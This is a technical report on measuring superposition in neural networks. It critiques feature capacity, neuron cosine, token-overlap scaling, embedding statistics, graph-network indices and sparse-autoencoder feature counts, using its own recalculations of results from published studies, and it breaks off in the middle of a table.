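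Codes with little overlap usually give feature vectors that are nearly perpendicular, but the two properties are not the same. The angle between two vectors stays the same if both rotate together. A code depends on which neurons receive positive weights, and this matters because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The following layers illustrate the difference for two clauses of two inputs each, where each clause vector is the sum of its inputs' columns (own calculations):

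| Clause vectors | Total capacity | Mean neuron cosine | Can solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| (2, 2) and (2, −2) | 2 | 0 | No |
| (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2) | 1.6 | 0.47 | Yes |

The second layer is the first one rotated by 45 degrees and stretched. Before biases, its neurons receive (2, 2) when the first clause is satisfied, (2, −2) when the second is, and (2, 0) when one input from each is on, which satisfies neither. The first neuron receives 2 in all three cases, so it contributes the same amount to the final output each time. The second receives 2, −2 and 0. The output of a ReLU neuron never falls as its input rises, so the second neuron's contribution in the unsatisfied case must lie between its contributions in the two satisfied cases, and no threshold on the final output can separate the unsatisfied case from both satisfied ones.

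In the third layer, the two codes share one neuron. With biases of −1, a satisfied clause produces a total output of at least 2, while an unsatisfied example produces at most 1, so the network can solve the task. This layer nevertheless scores worse than the second on both measures.

The weights outside a code also affect capacity. Three of the codes in the trained network contain six, four and five of the same nine neurons, and each pair of codes shares two or three. If the weights were 1 inside each code and 0 elsewhere, the three clauses would have a total capacity of 2.06. Changing the 0s in those nine neurons to −1 would raise the total to 2.76 with the same codes (own calculations). Adding up a clause's columns also hides the neurons with negative output weights, where the weights from the two inputs tend to have opposite signs and cancel.

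Adler, Alistarh and Shavit suspect that training finds overlapping codes because there are so many of them. With 16 neurons, there are about 520 million ways to give each of eight clauses its own neuron, but about 10²⁶ ways to give each clause a set of four neurons (own calculation). Many of these four-neuron assignments would not work, and the explanation remains a conjecture. However, it would apply even without the penalty that Lecomte and colleagues used.

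The codes contain information that neither measure captures. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and paired each input with the input whose column correlated most strongly with its own. This recovered the hidden formula almost perfectly once the network had about as many training examples as it needed to reach a low test error. The method relies on every clause having exactly two inputs, but in that case it shows whether the network has learned the formula.

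### Groups of identical neurons

Wide layers can also contain many neurons that do nearly the same thing. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) reviews evidence that neurons in the same layer gather into groups with similar outputs, especially when the starting weights are small. The number of groups typically grows during training, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one that slowly gains neurons.

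In one experiment, 1,000 neurons were trained to reproduce tanh(x). Their weight vectors, with biases included, ended up pointing in two opposite directions. If half point each way, the mean absolute cosine similarity between neurons is 1, the highest possible value, while the mean signed cosine similarity is −0.001 (own calculations). Neither value is evidence of superposition, because the task needs very few directions.

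With larger starting weights, a wide network can fit its training data while its weights barely change. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that, in one such regime, the relative change in a two-layer ReLU network's input weights approaches zero as the network becomes infinitely wide. Feature capacity and neuron cosine similarity then stay close to their random starting values, whatever the network has learned.

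*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) followed 200 ReLU neurons trained on only four points. The network fitted these points early, but the test loss fell much later. Over tens of thousands of further epochs, the neurons in each of two groups turned towards a common direction, and the learned function moved closer to the target. The cosines within each group thus rose towards 1 as the network generalised better, whereas in the Boolean networks better accuracy went with a lower cosine.

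### True and shuffled labels

A more direct test of capacity compares a network that has learned something general with one that can only memorise. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, by Göring, London and colleagues (2025), made this comparison by shuffling the labels, so that each training input received the label of another input chosen at random. A large network can memorise such labels, but nothing it learns from them helps with new inputs.

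The networks had four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons. Each of the 30 inputs was 1 or −1, and the target was a sum of eight terms, such as z_7, z_2z_7 and z_0z_2z_7. Each term is a parity, which means that its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of its inputs are −1. The terms also form a "merged staircase", in which they can be ordered so that each one introduces at least one new input. Only eight of the 30 inputs affect the answer. The test losses were:

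| Training examples | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 20,000 | 0.0000002 | 6.4 |

The first section of this report wrongly gave 6.4 as the loss for 100 examples. That figure is for the network trained on 20,000 shuffled labels.

Göring and colleagues plotted histograms of feature dimensionality, which is the same as capacity. With 100 examples, true and shuffled labels gave similar histograms. With 20,000 examples and true labels, most values in the first layer were near zero and a few were clearly larger. Göring and colleagues call this the optimal pattern, since only a few inputs matter. It did not appear in the first layer with shuffled labels, and it faded in deeper layers.

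The paper's figure shows nearly the reverse in the final layer, where the network trained on 20,000 shuffled labels had mostly zero values and a few larger ones, while the network trained on true labels had a diffuse distribution. The same shape would therefore indicate good generalisation in the first layer and memorisation in the last. Also, the columns in the first layer belong to known inputs, but those in deeper layers belong to the previous layer's neurons, which need not correspond to features.

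The values near zero in the first layer probably arise because training shrinks the vectors of irrelevant inputs. Crowding can't explain them, since thirty random vectors in 2,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular and have capacities of about 0.99 each. *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data* (Göring, Nam and colleagues) finds that training creates a strong imbalance between weights aligned with the task and other weights. Suppose the eight relevant inputs have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the other 22 have vectors of length 0.01 in random directions. Each irrelevant input then has a capacity of only about 0.02, because even a slight overlap with the long vectors outweighs its own short length. Total capacity falls from 29.6 at the start of training to about 8.5 (own calculations), which in this idealised case is a sign that the network has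 found the relevant inputs.

The experiments offer some support for this reading. The share of first-layer values equal to zero rose at around 1,000 training examples, roughly when the networks began to generalise far better than linear approximations of themselves. However, Göring and colleagues point out that one usually doesn't know which inputs are relevant. The values also depend on the training settings. Dividing the network's output by 0.0001 during training moved the distributions closer to zero.

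Göring and colleagues also computed "sample dimensionality", which applies the same formula to the activation vectors of training examples instead of to feature vectors. A 2023 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, gave reason to expect this measure to detect memorisation. It reported that, for toy models trained on small datasets, plots of the features look messy but plots of the activations for individual examples look orderly. In the wide networks, however, sample dimensionality did not distinguish true labels from shuffled ones. The toy models had two hidden dimensions, so the examples had to share dimensions, whereas 100 examples fit easily into 2,000 dimensions. With 20,000 examples, the average can't exceed 0.1 whatever the labels are (own calculation).

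### Reconciling the wide and narrow networks

In the Boolean networks, larger gains in accuracy accompanied larger rises in capacity across widths. Overlap may cause errors when a layer has too few neurons, but it can't explain errors that come from a lack of data. An eight-neuron network with many clauses may make errors mostly because of overlap, while a 2,000-neuron network trained on 100 examples may make them mostly because it has too little data. If so, capacity could predict accuracy in the first setting but not in the second.

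Adler, Alistarh and Shavit provide some evidence that a shortage of neurons causes errors. They trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 neurons on growing numbers of four-input clauses, and errors began to accumulate when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. The networks made these errors on their training examples, so a lack of data can't explain them. Adler et al. attribute the errors to a lack of room for the codes, but their results don't establish that total capacity measures that room.

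The other possibility is that the correlation in the narrow networks came from width, as the previous section suggested, and not from overlap. Göring and colleagues removed this common cause by keeping the width at 2,000 and changing the data. The final layer's capacities then predicted the test loss poorly.

Shuffling the labels in the Boolean experiment would help decide between these explanations. With shuffled labels, splitting could not improve test accuracy on average, because there would be no Boolean formula to learn. If total capacity still rose as much as it did with true labels, the original rise could not be evidence that the network had learned to separate its clauses. The formula for random vectors predicts a nearly equal rise.

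## Image classifiers and language models, where the features are unknown

In most of the networks discussed so far, the experimenters knew the features because they had designed the task. In image classifiers and language models the features are unknown, so nobody can compute feature capacity directly. Researchers compute cosines instead, but they compare different things in image classifiers than in language models.

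### Rows and columns without a feature list

Shi and colleagues explain that getting a vector for every feature of a trained network requires a hypothesis about how properties of the input relate to the hidden state, and then an estimate of the vectors. The usual choice is the linear representation hypothesis, under which the hidden state is roughly a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. This hypothesis doesn't specify which properties of the input are features.

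One could still apply the capacity formula to the columns of any weight matrix, but the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Two neurons with weights (2, 0) and (0, 1) have a total capacity of 2. If the inputs come from another network whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same neurons have weights (1.41, 1.41) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the total is 1.47. The neuron cosine is 0 in both cases, because rotating the inputs doesn't change the dot products between rows (own calculations). The cosine can therefore be used even if the individual inputs don't mean anything, although it still depends on their units.

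In language models, tokens can serve as the missing list of features. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and each has its own vector in the hidden space. If tokens count as features, these vectors are the columns of W, so their cosines measure the kind of overlap that capacity measures. The neuron cosine compares the rows of W instead.

### Image classifiers with lower cosines but similar accuracy

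Kong and colleagues trained classifiers with one hidden layer to categorize the photographs in CIFAR-100. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, first converted each photograph into 512 numbers, and its weights stayed fixed. The randomly split networks had a lower mean neuron cosine than the dense networks at every width tested, for α = 2 and α = 4.

The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, over ten trials. I calculated the last three columns, and the final one gives the factor by which the mask alone would multiply a signed mean cosine for α = 4.

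| Original neurons | Dense | Random split | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Effect of mask on cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.3 | 18.6 | 28% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.9 | 8.1 | 19% | 0.23 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 3.1 | 10% | 0.24 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 0.7 | 3% | 0.24 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 0.2 | 1% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.25 |

The accuracy gain almost disappears as the networks widen, but the cosine stays lower. Kong and colleagues interpret the lower cosine as evidence that splitting reduces interference at all widths, and say the gain shrinks because a wide dense network already has enough capacity. Both can be true if overlap does little harm in wide networks, but then the cosine is a poor proxy for harm, since a reduction can accompany 28% fewer errors or almost no change. The mask's effect barely depends on width, which also explains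 why the lower cosine persists.

Another experiment varied the number of categories. With ten original neurons, a random split gained 0.8 points on 40 categories, 3.3 on 60, 4.3 on 80 and 5.9 on 100. Increasing the number of neurons from 10 to 25 reduced the gain on 40 categories to 0.15 points, but when the number of categories also rose to 100, the gain stayed close to its original level, at about 0.9 (own calculations). Kong and colleagues use the number of categories as a rough proxy for the number of features and conclude that splitting helps most when there are many features per neuron. This is plausible, but the mask affects the cosine equally for 40 and 100 categories, so a drop in the cosine cannot be used to judge how many features there were per neuron.

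The missing feature list also limits what the experimenters can test. Their Gram split, which groups inputs by clustering, did no better than a random split (50.8% against 51.3% with four neurons). They suspect that the clusters missed the true features, but they can't check this without known features to compare the clusters with, such as the clauses in the Boolean task.

Even a large gain in accuracy can have a cause other than reduced interference. When Kong and colleagues trained the image-processing layers together with a four-neuron classifier, the dense network scored 1.0%, the same as guessing among 100 categories. Splitting by clusters raised this to 30.9% in one version of the experiment. Because the dense network had not learned the task, this gain may come as much from overcoming failed training as from reducing interference.

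### Why overlaps between tokens scale as 1/m

A language model predicts the next token from a hidden state h with m coordinates. It scores each token by the dot product w_i · h, where w_i is that token's vector in the output matrix, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed that overlap between these vectors explains why wider models make better predictions.

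The first experiments used the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, with 1,000 features in 10 to 100 dimensions and some features active more often than others. To control superposition, an extra training step either shrank every feature vector slightly, as ordinary weight decay does, or pushed its length towards 1. With enough shrinking, about as many features as there were dimensions kept vectors of length near 1, and the other vectors shrank to zero. With the push towards 1, the network represented all the features.

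When the network represented only about m features, its loss came from the features it dropped, so the effect of extra width depended on how common those features were. When it represented all of them, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. The loss fell faster than this only when a few features were far more common than the others.

The 1/m follows from geometry. If only feature j is active, the output for another feature i is roughly w_i · w_j. The correct output is 0, so the squared error is roughly (w_i · w_j)². For vectors of length 1 in random directions, this averages 1/m. The best possible arrangement barely lowers this average when there are many more vectors than dimensions, because the classical lower bound on the average squared cosine is then also close to 1/m.

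Liu and colleagues then measured the output matrices of four families of open models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5), ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They scaled each token's vector to length 1 and averaged the squared cosines over all pairs. The averages roughly followed 1/m, but the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them.

This result is weak evidence about what training does, because random vectors would give it too. With 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible average is 98.5% of the random value (own calculation). A trained model's average can therefore be well above the random value but at most 1.5% below it. An average near 1/m rules out widespread clustering of the token vectors, but it can't show that training separated them.

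Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are in strong superposition because every token has a non-zero vector and there are far more tokens than dimensions. An untrained model with random weights also meets both conditions. This report's definition of superposition also requires that the features can be read back, and the lengths and angles of the vectors do not establish that they can.

The spread of the overlaps would be more informative than their average. In the toy model, the squared overlaps between the most strongly represented features usually varied less than those between random vectors, so training had moved these features towards equal angles. One could test for this in language models by dividing the square of the mean absolute cosine by the mean squared cosine. The ratio is about 0.64 for random directions and 1 for equal angles (own calculation). The test needs only the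 mean and variance of the absolute cosines, which Liu and colleagues computed for every model but combined into the mean square.

### From overlap to prediction error

Liu and colleagues connected overlap to a language model's loss by considering a hidden state that points exactly along the correct token's vector. The other tokens' scores then depend on how much their vectors overlap with that one. When the overlaps are small, the part of the loss that changes with model size is proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps, so that part should fall as 1/m.

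Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted the loss as C/m^a plus a constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so this exponent partly reflects depth. In the slides for a conference talk on the paper, they fit separate terms for width and depth and get an exponent of 0.98 for width.

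The exponent is better evidence for Liu and colleagues' theory than the overlaps are. Overlaps near 1/m would be expected whatever caused the loss, so the fact that both fall with width does not show that one causes the other. In the toy model, Liu and colleagues changed the amount of superposition at a fixed width and saw the loss change, but they did not do the equivalent in language models. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, for example because errors average out across many neurons that do the same job. Liu and colleagues argue that this explanation applies to networks with more neurons than they need, not to language models. Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey that the fits support an empirical connection, but that its mechanism is not yet established.

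The prediction also has limits within the toy model. Guo and colleagues found that the loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width at which the network represents every feature. Below it, the loss depends only weakly on width.

Whether a language model is above such a threshold depends on how many features it has. Liu and colleagues use tokens as a stand-in for features, which they call a "naive mapping". Token frequencies follow a kind of power law that the toy model covers. But a property such as "this text is in French" has no token of its own, and "cat" and "Cat" are two tokens for nearly the same thing. Liu and colleagues suggest that the vocabulary size may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language. If tokens are the features, the part of the loss due to limited width should vanish once m reaches the vocabulary size, but if there are many more features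 than tokens, it should keep falling beyond that point.

### Two classes of embedding matrices

Models also have an input matrix, the embedding, which converts each token into the vector that the first layer receives. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) uses the cosines between these vectors to estimate how far from perpendicular unrelated directions in a model can be. This estimate, called the accepted deviation, is the mean of all pairwise cosines plus two standard deviations. Guha intends it to separate chance similarity from meaningful similarity, such as that between "cat" and "cats".

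Of the 45 models in Guha's table, 31 have an accepted deviation below 0.1 and the other 14 have one above 0.2. Guha interprets the first class as using superposition to pack many distinguishable directions into the space, and the second as lacking this structure in its embeddings. The newest models in the table are open-weight releases from 2025, such as DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.

By the earlier result for random cosines, the accepted deviation of random directions would be 2/√m. The table compares some of Guha's values with this baseline (own calculations in the last two columns):

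| Model | Dimensions | Accepted deviation | Random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 0.040 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 0.202 | 0.059 | 3.4 |
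| GPT OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.230 | 0.037 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 3,072 | 0.999 | 0.036 | 28 |

All 45 models are above the random value, so by this measure none has embeddings closer to perpendicular than chance. The correction also removes the gap between the classes. The ratios run from 1.4 to 4.5 in the low class and from 3.4 to 28 in the high class, and Gemma 3 1B, in the high class, is closer to chance than Llama 2 70B, in the low class.

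Guha also observes that, within the low class, models with more dimensions have a smaller accepted deviation, and suggests that they may be more stable at the expense of the number of directions they can hold. But random vectors get closer to perpendicular as dimensions increase. Relative to chance, the trend reverses, with a median ratio of 1.5 for low-class models with at most 3,072 dimensions and 2.8 for those with at least 7,168 (own calculations).

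The paper then converts the accepted deviation into a number of available directions. For Llama 2 7B, a standard formula for random vectors gives only about 277 directions, though the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Guha concludes that training packs directions far more efficiently than chance. A new formula, which Guha fits to vectors optimised for such packing, gives about 40 million directions.

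However, both formulas limit the largest cosine between any two vectors, whereas many pairs exceed the accepted deviation. If the cosines were normally distributed, about 12 million pairs of Llama 2 7B's tokens would exceed it. For 32,000 random vectors of the same size, the accepted deviation would be 0.031, and the formula for random vectors would then allow only about four directions (own calculations). The gap between 277 and 32,000 is therefore no evidence of efficient packing. Guha warns that the threshold is heuristic and the absolute numbers are unreliable, and recommends using them only to compare models. But the same mismatch affects those comparisons.

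### Where low and high cosines come from

Low cosines between the vectors in an embedding may be left over from their random starting values. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tracked a version of OLMo-1B with separate input and output matrices. After 20,000 training steps, the input vectors still had an average cosine of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output vectors. Later training may have moved them further. Guha notes that trained embeddings resemble random ones and suggests that models preserve this arrangement to avoid interference, but an input matrix that changes only slowly during training would also resemble a random one.

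Tying may also help explain the two classes. Nearly all of the high-class models are "tied", meaning they use one matrix for both input and output. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, using the best linear map to align their matrices. The tied vectors had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors. The output layer dominates the early training of a tied matrix, so the matrix's cosines reflect its role in prediction more than its role in representing input. Tying is not the whole explanation, since Guha found exceptions in both classes.

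Qwen2.5 0.5B, a model in the high class, appears in both studies. Its accepted deviation of 0.36 implies a mean squared cosine of at least 0.026, or 23 times 1/m (own calculation). If the model is tied, as nearly all models in its class are, the same bound applies to its output matrix. Overlaps can therefore shrink in proportion to 1/m from one model to the next while staying far above the level of random vectors.

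However, high cosines in an output matrix are not necessarily harmful. Adding the same vector to every token's output vector changes all scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, the token vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1. Adding (0, 3) to both gives (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which have a cosine of 0.8, but the model's predictions stay the same (own calculation). Subtracting the average token vector before computing cosines would remove this ambiguity. In a tied model, the shift would also change the input vectors, so the rest of the network would have to compensate.

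Low cosines do not guarantee that features can be read back. Shi and colleagues point out that a decoder may fail to recover sums of vectors even when every pair is well separated, because many small overlaps can add up. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of only 0.016. If 100 other features are active, each with strength 1, the interference in a linear readout is typically about 0.16, against a signal of 1. With 1,000 active features, it is about 0.49 (own calculations). Whether such a layer can keep its features apart depends on how many are active at once, and neither the weights nor the vocabulary size gives that number.

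## Measures designed to avoid these faults

Capacity and the neuron cosine depend only on the weights, so they can't show which features occur together, whether a decoder can read them, or which ones the network gets wrong. Researchers have proposed other measures that use some of this information. Each one requires a list of features, a reliable sparse autoencoder, or a task with a separate answer for every feature, and these are hard to get for most trained networks.

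### Features per effective axis

Total capacity can't distinguish a pentagon from two perpendicular features. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this by counting features and dimensions separately. They collect k feature vectors in a matrix and compute its singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, which measure how far the vectors extend along each of their main axes. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares p_i, and the effective rank is

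EffRank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is three times the other, the effective rank is 1.75 (own calculation). The superposition index is then the number of features per effective axis:

SI = k / EffRank

The index says little about the angles between features, so Pertl and colleagues add a second measure, the Welch-normalised overlap. Let q be the average squared cosine over all pairs of feature vectors, and r the number of dimensions they occupy (the effective rank, rounded up). Random vectors have an average of 1/r. The lowest possible average is the classical Welch bound, B = (k − r)/(r(k − 1)), or 0 if there are no more features than dimensions. The overlap is

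WNO = (q − B) / (1/r − B)

so 0 is the best possible arrangement, 1 is as good as random, and anything above 1 is worse than random. The table applies these formulas to vectors of length 1 in two neurons (own calculations):

| Arrangement | Features | Effective rank | Superposition index | Welch-normalised overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two antipodal pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
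| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three features on each of two perpendicular vectors | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Two opposite clusters of three, 30 degrees apart within each | 6 | 1.86 | 3.23 | 2.67 |

The superposition index distinguishes the first three layers, which have the same total capacity and neuron cosine. The Welch-normalised overlap does not, because every tight frame of equal-length vectors reaches the Welch bound, but it does detect the uneven clusters in the last row. Neither measure distinguishes the hexagon from the fifth arrangement, where three features have the same vector and no decoder could tell them apart in general.

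The overlap is also hard to compare between layers with different numbers of features, because the gap between the random value and the Welch bound shrinks as features are added. If the average squared cosine is 10% above the random value, the overlap is 1.4 for five features in two dimensions but 7.5 for 50,000 features in 768 dimensions (own calculation).

### Graph networks of different widths and architectures

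Pertl and colleagues applied these measures to graph neural networks, which take a set of nodes joined by edges as input. Each layer updates every node's activations using those of its neighbours, and a pooling step then combines the nodes into one vector for the whole graph. For graph-level features, the researchers averaged the vectors of all graphs in a class. For node-level features, they trained a linear classifier to detect a property and used its weights as the feature's direction. The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the feature's own vector, as the three-feature matrix in the first section showed.

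In the first task, each graph is a chain of 20 nodes, and most nodes have one of 16 types. The network has to report which types occur on two adjacent nodes. Pertl and colleagues varied the width of the last layer and trained 16 networks at each setting. As the layer widened, both measures fell, rose at around 16 neurons, and then fell again. In wide layers, the graph-level features came close to the best possible arrangement, while the node-level features often overlapped at least as much as random vectors.

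They attribute the temporary rise to a wider layer first spreading out the features it already has, then using the extra room to learn new ones. The peak usually came when the number of learned features stopped growing. That number is the numerator of the superposition index, so the index can rise without the existing features overlapping more.

The pattern appeared in all three architectures tested. It was smoothest in graph convolutional networks (GCN), which average over neighbours, and the peaks were usually smaller in graph attention networks (GAT), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Graph isomorphism networks (GIN) add up the neighbours and pass the sum through a small neural network.

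A second task had only four underlying features, namely whether a graph contains rings of three, four, five or six nodes. The layers had 16 neurons, so every feature could have had its own dimension. Many networks still had a superposition index above 1, including some with perfect test accuracy. The next table gives the percentage of networks in which at least one pair of features had an absolute cosine above 0.9. Mean pooling averages each neuron's activation over the nodes, and max pooling takes its largest activation.

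| Architecture | Nodes, mean pooling | Nodes, max pooling | Graph, mean pooling | Graph, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8 | 78.8 | 44.9 | 20.2 |
| GIN | 44.4 | 41.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 |
| GAT | 64.1 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 12.2 |

Pertl and colleagues conclude that max pooling reduces sharing between node-level features. The evidence is good for the GCN. In the other two architectures, the drops are small enough to be due to chance, given about 250 networks per architecture (own calculation), and sharing became more common at the graph level.

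Four features in 16 neurons are not in superposition as defined here, however much they overlap. The index can exceed 1 because it compares the features with the axes in use rather than the width of the layer. In some networks trained on the first task, the graph vectors occupied fewer dimensions than there were learned features, so overlap was unavoidable. One cause was ReLU neurons that output zero for every graph.

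### What the graph measures still require

Researchers have to name the features in advance and decide which ones the network has learned. Pertl and colleagues kept a node-level feature if its classifier reached an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. They kept a class if the network recognised at least half of its examples.

Some check of this kind is necessary because angles don't measure length. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) warns that a nearly absent feature can have a feature dimensionality of 1. Its example is a feature with vector w_i = (10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁶) next to two others at (1, 0) and (0, 1). But the paper's formula omits the step of scaling w_i to length 1, and with that step the value is about 2 × 10⁻¹² (own calculation). The warning is still correct for a tiny vector that is perpendicular to all the others. The paper's remedy is to check the vector's squared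 length as well.

Preprocessing also affects the results. Before computing the effective rank for classes, Pertl and colleagues subtract the average class vector from each class vector, which removes one dimension. Sixteen perpendicular class vectors of equal length then have an index of 16/15, or 1.07, and two such vectors have an index of 2, although the vectors do not overlap in either case (own calculations).

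These measures do not solve the problem of rescaled neurons either. In the earlier example with feature vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), halving one neuron's input weights and doubling its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged but raises the Welch-normalised overlap from 0 to 0.72 and the superposition index from 1 to 1.06 (own calculation).

### Effective features from a sparse autoencoder

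The entropy measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, introduced in the first section, does not need a list of features, because a sparse autoencoder supplies the directions. With p_i as direction i's share of the total activation, the number of effective features F and the superposition measure ψ are

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i) and ψ = F/m

The formula is the same as for the effective rank, but it uses shares of activity instead of shares of the singular values. If the autoencoder finds the right features and they are equally active, ψ is 1 for two perpendicular features, 2 for two antipodal pairs and 2.5 for the pentagon (own calculations).

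F falls when features are unequally active. If one of the pentagon's features accounts for 90% of the activation and the other four for 2.5% each, F is 1.59 and ψ is 0.79 (own calculation). The five features are still in superposition, because they can't all have perpendicular vectors in two neurons, however rarely some of them are active. But the paper treats F as the number of neurons needed to avoid interference, which would mean that a ψ below 1 rules out superposition. ψ is better understood as a measure of how widely activity is spread across features.

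To validate the measure, the researchers trained 100 toy autoencoders with 20 features in five neurons, at sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. They computed reference values directly from the weights, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations and computed ψ from its output. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. The inverse of the dimensions-per-feature ratio, ‖W‖²/m, also worked well on the toy models' weights but failed on the weights of the sparse autoencoders, where it gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 instead of 1 to 4. The correlation is good evidence that ψ ranks toy models correctly, but it does not show that the absolute values are right. The reference values also came from another measure of the same kind, not from a count of features that a decoder could recover.

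### What the entropy measure found

The researchers describe their applications as preliminary. One used small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence, including some whose weights a compiler had generated from a program. The compiled reversal network had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. When the researchers compressed it into fewer dimensions, ψ rose from about 0.3 to 1 and then stopped. Further compression reduced the number of effective features along with the number of dimensions, and the network eventually failed at the task. This is probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, so they lack the sparsity that makes superposition worthwhile.

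Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the number of effective features by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Both results make sense if the network spreads each feature over several neurons so that losing one doesn't erase the feature. This redundancy would leave room for fewer features.

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the count was highest in an early layer, where about 21,000 of the autoencoder's directions were active. The paper gives the number of effective features as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption. Dividing these by the layer's 512 dimensions gives a ψ of 10.9 or 19.5 (own calculations). Only the second matches the paper's statement that the layer holds 20 times as many features as neurons.

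Another experiment followed a network learning addition modulo 53. The network first memorised its training examples and only later generalised, a delayed transition known as grokking. The number of effective features dropped sharply during this transition. Over training, that number had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's complexity. The correlation comes from a single training run in which both quantities declined, and two declining quantities will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated.

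The largest set of experiments concerned adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs slightly altered to mislead it. This training sometimes increased superposition, although Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, which implies that adversarial training should reduce it. The number of effective features rose by up to 100% on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Networks with eight hidden neurons lost features on every task, while networks with 512 gained them even with ten classes. The researchers conclude that networks add protective features when they have spare capacity and lose features when they do not.

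### Dependence on the autoencoder

The feature count depends on how the researcher trains the autoencoder. On a task with a known structure, the count levelled off as the autoencoder grew, provided the penalty on activations was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into ever finer parts, and with a penalty of 10, most features disappeared. The paper therefore recommends comparing only networks measured with identical settings.

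Identical settings may not make the counts comparable between networks. The reconstruction error grows with the square of the activations, while the penalty grows in proportion to them, so halving all activations has the same effect as doubling the penalty (own derivation). If dropout or adversarial training changes the size of a network's activations, the count could change even though the features do not. Scaling the activations to a fixed size first would rule this out.

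A more basic problem is that the learned directions may not be the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine of at least 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

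They also tested language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, with autoencoders whose directions had to stay random or close to their random starting values. The restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as normal ones:

| Test | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a direction is active from a description of it | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept from one direction | 0.69 | 0.72 |
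| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in the closest matches were not completely random, since they could move up to 37 degrees from where they started. With fully fixed directions, the last score fell to about 0.6. Shi and colleagues add that the other parts of these autoencoders were still trained, and that fixed random directions did much worse in a different study that tested control over one behaviour of GPT-2.

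Korznikov and colleagues show that good reconstructions and plausible descriptions are not enough to establish that the directions used to compute ψ are the network's features. They did not compute effective features, so their results do not show that ψ is wrong. A useful control would be to compute ψ again with random directions. If dropout or adversarial training changed both values by the same amount, the change would not depend on having found the network's features.

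### Counting the features that a decoder can read

Shi and colleagues propose two measures based on recovery. The first, the packing degree, is

κ = |F| / m

where F is the largest set of features that meets the overlap and recovery conditions from the first section, with a single decoder of a stated type. A packing degree above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than it has neurons.

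The result depends heavily on the type of decoder. Take the pentagon with five independent features that are each on in 1% of inputs and otherwise off, and require an R² of at least 0.9 (own calculations):

| Decoder | R² for each feature | Packing degree |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear decoder | 0.40 | 0 |
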